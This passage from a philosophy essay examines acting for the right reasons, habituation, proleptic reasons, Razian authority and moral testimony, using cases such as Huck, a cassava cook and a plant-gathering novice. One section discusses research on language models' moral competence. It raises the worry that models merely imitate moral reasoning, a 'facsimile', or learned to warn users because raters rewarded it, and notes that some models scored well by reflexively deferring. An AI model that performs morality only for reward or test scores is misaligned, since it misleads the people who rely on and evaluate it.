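4. From then on the state makes the bird avoid monarchs, and it got this job *because* it indicated that pattern.

The bird now acts as it does partly because of what the state indicates, and the explanation for this lies in the bird's own history. For Dretske, this makes the reason the bird's own. A thermostat differs because the explanation lies in the purposes of the engineer who connected its sensor to the boiler. An instinct differs too, because selection explains why the surviving birds are the ones with a certain wiring but, in Dretske's view, doesn't explain why this particular bird has it.

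But the bird will also avoid harmless butterflies with the same markings. Its brain state indicates the markings, and responds to poison only to the extent that the two occur together. So even if learning gives the bird a reason of its own, that reason may be "it has those markings" rather than "it's poisonous".

When the lesson comes from an evaluator, the learner's reason is further removed from the consideration behind the lesson. If parents scold a child whenever it picks a poisonous berry, and all the poisonous berries taste bitter, the child learns to avoid bitterness because bitterness led to scolding, and the parents scold because of the poison. On Dretske's account, the child's reason for avoiding the berries would be their bitterness, and only the parents would have the poison as a reason.

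### Four cases

The views differ on four cases. The first is Huck as Arpaly reads him. The second is a cook who lets her cassava pulp stand for two days because her elders did, without knowing that this removes a slow poison. The third is a child who refuses bitter berries in a region where the poisonous berries, and no others, are bitter. The fourth is a trained chatbot that warns users against loans they can't afford, but says it is following company policy. Suppose tests that varied the users' incomes and the policy separately have shown that only the incomes affect whether it gives the warning.

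The table shows what each view seems to imply about whether the agent acts for the consideration that makes the behaviour right (Jim's personhood, the poison in the second and third cases, and the user's hardship).

| | Huck | Cook | Child | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be able to state the reason | No | No | No | No, unless better questions draw it out |
| Concern de re | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it has concerns at all |
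| Sensitivity plus a seeming reason | Yes | Unclear | Only if bitterness seems like a warning | Yes, if anything seems to it to be a reason |
| Felt authority | Yes, if Jim's personhood feels like a demand | No | No | Only if it has feelings |
| Knowing how to use the fact | Yes, in part | No | No | Yes, as far as the skill extends |
| Recruitment by learning | Yes, if he learned it from Jim | No | No, only for the bitterness | Yes, for the income |

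The cook is the hardest case for Cullity. Her behaviour doesn't vary with the poison, since she would treat a harmless root in the same way. But his first condition allows indirect sensitivity, to cover people who learn a fact from someone else's testimony. If an elder who knew about the poison had told her that the waiting was necessary, she would be indirectly sensitive to the poison. If nobody ever knew about it, and the custom spread only because families who followed it did better, a causal chain still links the poison to her waiting. Dennett's description fits this second version well. The cook may also have a good reason that she can state, which is that people who follow her elders' methods tend to stay healthy.

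Whether poison is the child's reason for avoiding bitter berries depends on what the bitterness means to the child. An expert forager may use the same cue, but as evidence of poison. One could tell them apart by offering each a bitter berry that everyone is visibly eating without harm. The forager might try it, but a child who simply dislikes the taste won't. If bitterness and poison always occur together in the child's home region, the child will reliably avoid poison there, but this doesn't make poison the child's reason, just as a perfect market wouldn't make the grocer care about fairness.

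On most of these views, the chatbot can act for the right reason even though it names the wrong one. A more serious worry is that it learned to warn people because raters rewarded warnings, which makes it look like the grocer. But the grocer would change his prices if fairness stopped being profitable, whereas a chatbot that keeps warning people after training does so without further reward. Children also learn kindness partly from praise, and we don't conclude from this that kind adults all act for praise. The chatbot's persistence could still be habit, so the better test is whether its warnings track users' hardship in unfamiliar cases, such as a user with a good income and ruinous debts.

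### Right answers and right reasons in language models

Researchers who evaluate language models have recently drawn the same distinction. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use two terms from Haas and colleagues (2026). *Moral performance* is producing acceptable outputs, and *moral competence* is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. A test that only scores outputs can't detect this, just as checking a grocer's prices can't show whether he charges fairly from duty or, like Kant's grocer, from self-interest.

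Libert and colleagues look for competence in how a model's choices change, without assuming that either choice is correct. In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five versions that differ only in wording, combined each with five price increases, from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension, and ran each combination 100 times. The other scenarios involve a chemical spill and a question about a bank's data policies. They then scored four properties:

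- *Stability* ($S$): rewording the scenario doesn't change how often the model chooses an option.
- *Monotonicity* ($M$): as the stakes rise, the model's choices may shift in one direction but don't swing back and forth.
- *Decisiveness* ($D$): the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability* ($P$): if added information makes everyone involved want the same permitted option, the model chooses it.

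The overall score is

$$C = \big(S \cdot M \cdot D \cdot \max(0, P)\big)^{1/4}$$

so a zero on any property makes the total zero. None of the nine models they tested averaged more than 0.75 over the three scenarios. For eight of the nine, rewording alone changed the rate of a choice by more than 50 percentage points somewhere in the tests, and the largest change was 99 points. Doing well in one scenario also didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the bank.

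These results don't show that the models ignore morally relevant facts, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the more expensive plan 96 percent of the time to 2 percent as the price rose. A high score also doesn't show that a model acts for the right reasons. In the chemical spill case, several smaller models did well by consistently deferring to an engineer, however serious the danger became. Ron the extremist would do well too, since no rewording would lead him to kill Tamara. Libert and colleagues present their conditions as a minimum that any coherent moral outlook must meet, so a model could meet them all and still be a facsimile. They also warn that training models to score well might make them rigid.

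They offer two explanations for the instability, and their data fit both. Either a model has an underlying policy that surface details disturb, or it has no such policy and is only responding to the wording. The second explanation comes close to denying that the models act for moral reasons. One could also deny this on other grounds. A strict Kantian would ask whether the system can endorse its impulses on reflection. If Coetsee is right that appreciating a reason ultimately depends on feeling its authority, a system with no feelings has no reasons of its own, however it behaves in tests.

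Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They treat each capacity as a separate question and ask for evidence beyond performance. They coin the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds, but they don't claim that every psychological description of a machine is mistaken. They recount that Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Language models have broken that practical link between speech and thought. This is a problem for using articulation to test whether someone has a reason, because a model that can defend any choice it makes might pass. Huck would fail the test because he could say nothing in his own defence.

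A demand for coherence has a similar difficulty. Holton remarks that it is easy to imagine Huck going the other way, and in Tom's company he more or less did. His policy towards Jim is unstable by Libert and colleagues' standards, and anyone depending on him would be right to worry. But that doesn't settle what moved him when he lied to the slave hunters. A person can act for a good reason once and fail to act for it another time because someone described the situation differently, and the same could be true of a model.

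## Learning to value what one does not yet understand

Nobody set out to teach Huck to protect Jim, but most people learn what matters from others who already know it, or think they do. They have to follow the lessons before they see the point. They may be grateful afterwards, but at the time they can't tell whether the lessons are any good, so it isn't obvious that they can reasonably follow feedback without understanding the reasons for it.

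### The that and the because

Aristotle thought that moral learning has to begin with judgments the learner can't yet explain. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.4), he distinguishes *the that*, knowing that an act is right or shameful, from *the because*, knowing why. A child may know that laughing at a classmate's stammer is shameful long before they can explain what humiliation does to people. Aristotle says students of ethics need a good upbringing because it gives them starting points, or at least makes these easy to acquire. Someone who doesn't yet know which acts are right or shameful will learn little from arguments about why they are.

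Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, asks how a learner acquires "the that", the knowledge that particular actions are noble. A child can believe its mother when she says that owning up is noble, but in Burnyeat's view the child hasn't really learned this until it values such acts for being noble and so enjoys doing them. Practice helps because people can enjoy some activities, such as playing in an orchestra, only once they already do them.

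According to Aristotle, most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear the penalty, while a well-brought-up young person avoids it because it would be shameful. Burnyeat treats shame as a halfway stage, in which the young person already wants to do what is noble and minds failing, but still depends on others to point out which acts are noble. On this reading, habituation provides a kind of knowledge. As Smith (1988) explains Burnyeat's claim, habits that merely happen to agree with right reason would not be an adequate starting point. A child who shares its biscuits only to earn a sweet has the habit but lacks "the that", the knowledge that sharing is noble.

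The account may be weakest in its appeal to pleasure. Admitting to breaking a window is unpleasant, and it can stay unpleasant for people of excellent character. A rival reading of Aristotle therefore gives pain the main role, first through punishment and later through shame and regret. Both readings have the same gap, because having a feeling isn't enough to tell the learner what the feeling is about. A child who blushes when a teacher catches it laughing may be ashamed of having laughed or only of having been caught.

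### The paradox of moral education

In 1963, the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters described a puzzle about this kind of upbringing. We want people to act on reasons they understand. Small children can't understand most of these reasons, so adults have to train them by habit, example and reward. But such training bypasses reason and seems likely to produce people who act from habit. Peters asked how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that this is not a logical paradox but is still a difficulty for followers of Aristotle, who never explained in detail how habituation leads to autonomy.

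Vigani replies in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding of what Aristotle meant by habit. Looking round the table before taking the last potato is a habit, but unlike nail-biting, which happens regardless of the circumstances, it consists in paying attention to other people. Vigani suggests that virtuous people come to see situations correctly partly by forming habits like this.

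What the child practises then matters a great deal. If its parents praise it every time it hands something over, it may learn only to hand things over. If they praise it for sharing grapes but stop it from sharing its medicine, or a toy that belongs to a friend, it has to attend to the differences between the cases, and the reasons for sharing concern those differences. So training that offers no reasons can still prepare a child to recognise them, though this isn't guaranteed. Plenty of adults have good habits that they have never examined, and Peters himself thought that how children get from habit to reason was partly a question for developmental research.

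### Proleptic reasons

Unlike small children, who have no say in their training, adults sometimes choose training whose point they can't yet see. The philosopher Agnes Callard has asked how that can be rational. In remarks published in Leiter Reports (2018), she gives the example of a music appreciation class. The reason to take it would be the value of classical music, but people who already saw that value wouldn't need the class. So it seems that nobody could have a reason to get interested in anything new.

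Callard (2017) argues in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that believing classical music is valuable, as the student may already do, is only part of valuing it. Following Samuel Scheffler, she holds that people who value something believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons to act, and feel that all this is warranted. Her mother values opera and might spend a great deal on a trip to Bayreuth. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, so her friends would be baffled if she went.

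Agnes Callard distinguishes two ways of changing oneself. On a visit to her family in Hungary, she decided to give up vegetarianism because refusing her hosts' food made her a bad guest. She calls this *self-cultivation* because she already valued hospitality and knew exactly what she would gain. When she began a doctorate in Classics, she could have described what she hoped to gain only vaguely, as a fulfilling life. She calls this *aspiration* because she was trying to acquire a new value.

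Callard argues that aspirants act on *proleptic reasons*, a term from a Greek word for anticipation. Her main example is a pair of music students, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down an easy way of getting one that taught her nothing about music. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she sometimes has to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. Her reason for listening has a near face, which is whatever appeals to her now, such as the grade, and a far face, which is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. Callard doesn't think these are two reasons added together, because a person fully moved by the value of music wouldn't need the grade.

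In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) says that the aspirant knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. So if an aspirant like Jane finds a quartet dull and her teacher tells her to listen again, she has some reason to suspect her own ear, whereas someone buying a car can complain if it doesn't match what she wanted.

Callard's opponents include decision theorists, who usually judge a choice by the preferences of the person choosing. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that this standard fails for choices that will change someone's core preferences, such as having a child, because it would be arbitrary to favour either the old preferences or the new ones. L. A. Paul suggested that such a choice might be rational if the person wants to gain new preferences as an end in itself. Callard objects that this wish would support too many choices, since it is as much a reason to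 emigrate as to have a child.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, so he ran anyway. Running became easier, and he noticed more things to like about it, until he loved it for itself. At every stage ordinary desires gave him enough reason to run. It is also not unusual for two aims to shape each other. An athlete who wants both to win and to face people who might beat him looks for strong opponents he has a chance of beating, and nobody posits a two-faced reason to explain that.

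Callard replies that a desire explains only the pursuit of what would satisfy it. If Jane has a faint liking for music, a few pleasant tunes should satisfy it, so the liking doesn't explain why she wants to like music more. Katsafanas has a simpler explanation, which is that Jane can see that people she respects get a great deal out of music, and she wants to find out what they get from it. He notes that all of Callard's aspirants have such models to learn from.

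This seems enough to explain why Jane enrols, but it explains the later weeks of the course less well. If her friends confessed in the first week that they had only ever pretended to enjoy classical music, she would lose most of her reason for being there. If they confessed in the tenth week, she might stay because she had heard something in the quartets herself, although she still couldn't say what. Over those weeks her reason for going shifts from trust in other people to the music, and "proleptic" is a reasonable name for the stage in between, whether or not it marks a new kind of reason. How reasonable it is for her to attend in the early weeks depends on whom she trusts.

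### When deferring beats judging for oneself

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anything could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His main answer is the *normal justification thesis*. An authority is normally justified if its subjects would comply better with the reasons that apply to them anyway by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Its subjects don't have to understand the reasons or have them explained.

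Imagine a novice who gathers wild plants in unfamiliar country. One plant in five is poisonous. Eating a harmless plant is worth 1, eating a poisonous one costs 20, and leaving a plant alone is worth 0. The novice judges 70 percent of plants correctly, whether they are harmless or poisonous. A local guide has an error rate of $e$ on both kinds. Following the guide is then worth, on average per plant,

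$$V(e) = 0.8\,(1-e) - 0.2\,e \times 20 = 0.8 - 4.8e$$

The table compares the novice's options if the guide is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Policy | Average value per plant |
|---|---|
| Trust one's own judgement | −0.64 |
| Eat nothing | 0 |
| Follow the guide | 0.32 |
| Eat only what both approve | 0.38 |

The guide does better than the novice as long as she is wrong less than 30 percent of the time. But a novice who can't tell plants apart can always eat nothing, and following the guide is better than that only if her error rate is below one in six. If it is between one in six and 30 percent, he shouldn't follow her even though she knows more than he does, so knowing more than the learner isn't enough when the learner has a safe alternative.

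The last row shows an exception to another of Raz's claims, that a directive should replace the subject's own weighing of the reasons rather than add to it. This is often good advice, but here the novice does slightly better if he keeps a veto, because he catches some of the poisonous plants that the guide misses. The veto helps only if their mistakes are unrelated. If he learned everything he knows from her, he will repeat her mistakes and the veto won't protect him. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, the veto does harm when the guide is wrong less than about 8 percent of the time, because he loses more by rejecting good food than he gains by avoiding poison.

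Raz discusses a narrower kind of veto in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he distinguishes *clear* mistakes from *great* ones. A total of thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing unless they add the numbers again. A much smaller mistake can be obvious at a glance, for instance if the total is a whole number but exactly one of the numbers added is not. Someone could therefore leave the adding to an authority and still reject a total that is clearly wrong.

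The novice also has to know how good the guide is. Placani (2021) doubts that people can usually know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions. In the plant case, people can find out from the guide's record. At the break-even error rate, one in 21 of the plants she approves would be poisonous. A guide that bad would have less than a 5 percent chance of approving 62 plants without anyone who ate them falling ill. Checking her record requires no knowledge of botany, but it works only if the poison acts quickly, because the harm from a slow poison like the one in cassava would not show up in the record.

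Some critics reject Raz's approach altogether. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) sets it against Robert Wolff's view that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, because autonomous people decide for themselves what to do. Yet a novice who checks the guide's record and then follows her has used his own judgement about whom to follow. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas) discusses Stephen Darwall's objection that better results don't give anyone a right to be obeyed. An investor has no right to command her neighbours just because they would be richer if they obeyed her. That seems correct, but a learner can decide whether to follow advice without knowing whether the adviser has a right to be obeyed. Raz himself makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry.

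### What moral testimony leaves out

Many philosophers think that morality is another exception. Few people mind taking a botanist's word about a plant, but something seems wrong with taking another person's word that an act is immoral. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

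Suppose the friend is right. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong and act accordingly, but she lacks what Hills calls *moral understanding*. People who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Eleanor can't tell whether she may eat oysters, or eggs from a neighbour's hens. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, oysters may be fine and eggs from cramped cages may not be. If it is wrong because of the climate, beef is much worse than chicken. Her friend's verdict fits both explanations, so she can't answer these questions from the verdict alone. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) lists other possible explanations of what is wrong with trusting such a verdict, including that it damages a person's character. Robert Hopkins argued in 2007 that testimony can pass on moral knowledge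 but that some further norm forbids relying on it.

Hills concludes that people have reason not to settle moral questions on someone else's word. Moral understanding is worth having, as *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts, and bare testimony doesn't provide it. But it doesn't follow that Eleanor would do better to ignore her friend. If she can't work the matter out herself, ignoring reliable testimony leaves her with neither understanding nor knowledge, and it doesn't help the animals.

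Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) describes a case that is harder for Hills to explain. Peter lives in a shared house whose members choose new housemates together. The women sometimes find a candidate sexist, and Peter usually can't see it. At first he wants them to prove it to him each time. But he is bad at recognising the evidence, so insisting on his own judgement keeps him wrong about the candidates and ignorant of the signs. If he trusts the women and watches what they react to, he may eventually notice the interruptions and the small jokes himself. Deference can help Peter reach understanding, because it lets him accept that a candidate is sexist before he can see why.

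Testimony can also contain more than a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener work together. For example, Eleanor could ask her friend about oysters.

Even a complete explanation of why something is valuable may not give someone all the grounds for valuing it. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) compares a student who memorises a list of great writers that includes Shakespeare with one who reads the plays and comes to see how good they are. The reader has better grounds for thinking Shakespeare great, although he may be unable to say what they are. His teacher can point him to a scene, but her description can't replace the experience of reading it. Ebels-Duggan thinks that love of a particular person works in the same way. If she is right, Hills's test is too demanding where it requires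 people to explain their reasons, and it has the same problem as the articulation requirement. Eleanor most clearly lacks the ability to judge new cases correctly, and the reader of Shakespeare has that ability, since he can tell that a play is good when nobody has recommended it.

### Learning and conforming

While the teacher is present, a learner working toward understanding may behave exactly like one who merely conforms. Suppose the guide tells two apprentices, Lena and Max, to leave alone any plant with milky sap. Both obey and earn the same praise.

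Then they see the guide's own family eating dandelion leaves, which have milky sap. Max concludes that dandelions are an exception and otherwise keeps his rule. Lena is puzzled, because she had assumed that the rule had a reason and that the reason would cover dandelions too, so she asks the guide. The guide explains that the sap of many spurges burns the skin and the stomach, so it is a useful warning sign for a beginner. Lena now treats the sap as evidence of poison and begins to wonder about plants that are poisonous without it, such as hemlock.

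A pupil's questions alone are weak evidence that he is learning to value something. He may ask "Why?" because teachers like curious pupils, just as Brad might praise a symphony to please his examiner. A better sign is that the answer changes what he does in cases the teacher hasn't mentioned. This sign needn't involve speech. Jane may never find words for what she hears in the quartets, but if she begins to notice when a performance she expected to admire is lifeless, she is no longer just repeating her teacher's opinions.

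Willingness to revise is good only in moderation. A young cassava cook may find that nobody can tell her why the pulp has to stand for so long. If she concludes that there is no reason and shortens the wait, she will slowly poison her family. She should keep to the full wait while she looks for the reason. Similarly, Milli and colleagues' robot keeps obeying orders it can't explain once it suspects that it is missing a feature.

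A teacher's reactions affect which kind of learner a student becomes. Callard recalls that her best teacher often answered a student's remark with "Another sentence", and that after a moment of panic the student would find more to say. If the guide had scolded Lena for doubting the rule about the sap, Lena would have had good reason to copy Max, who was getting the same praise for less trouble.
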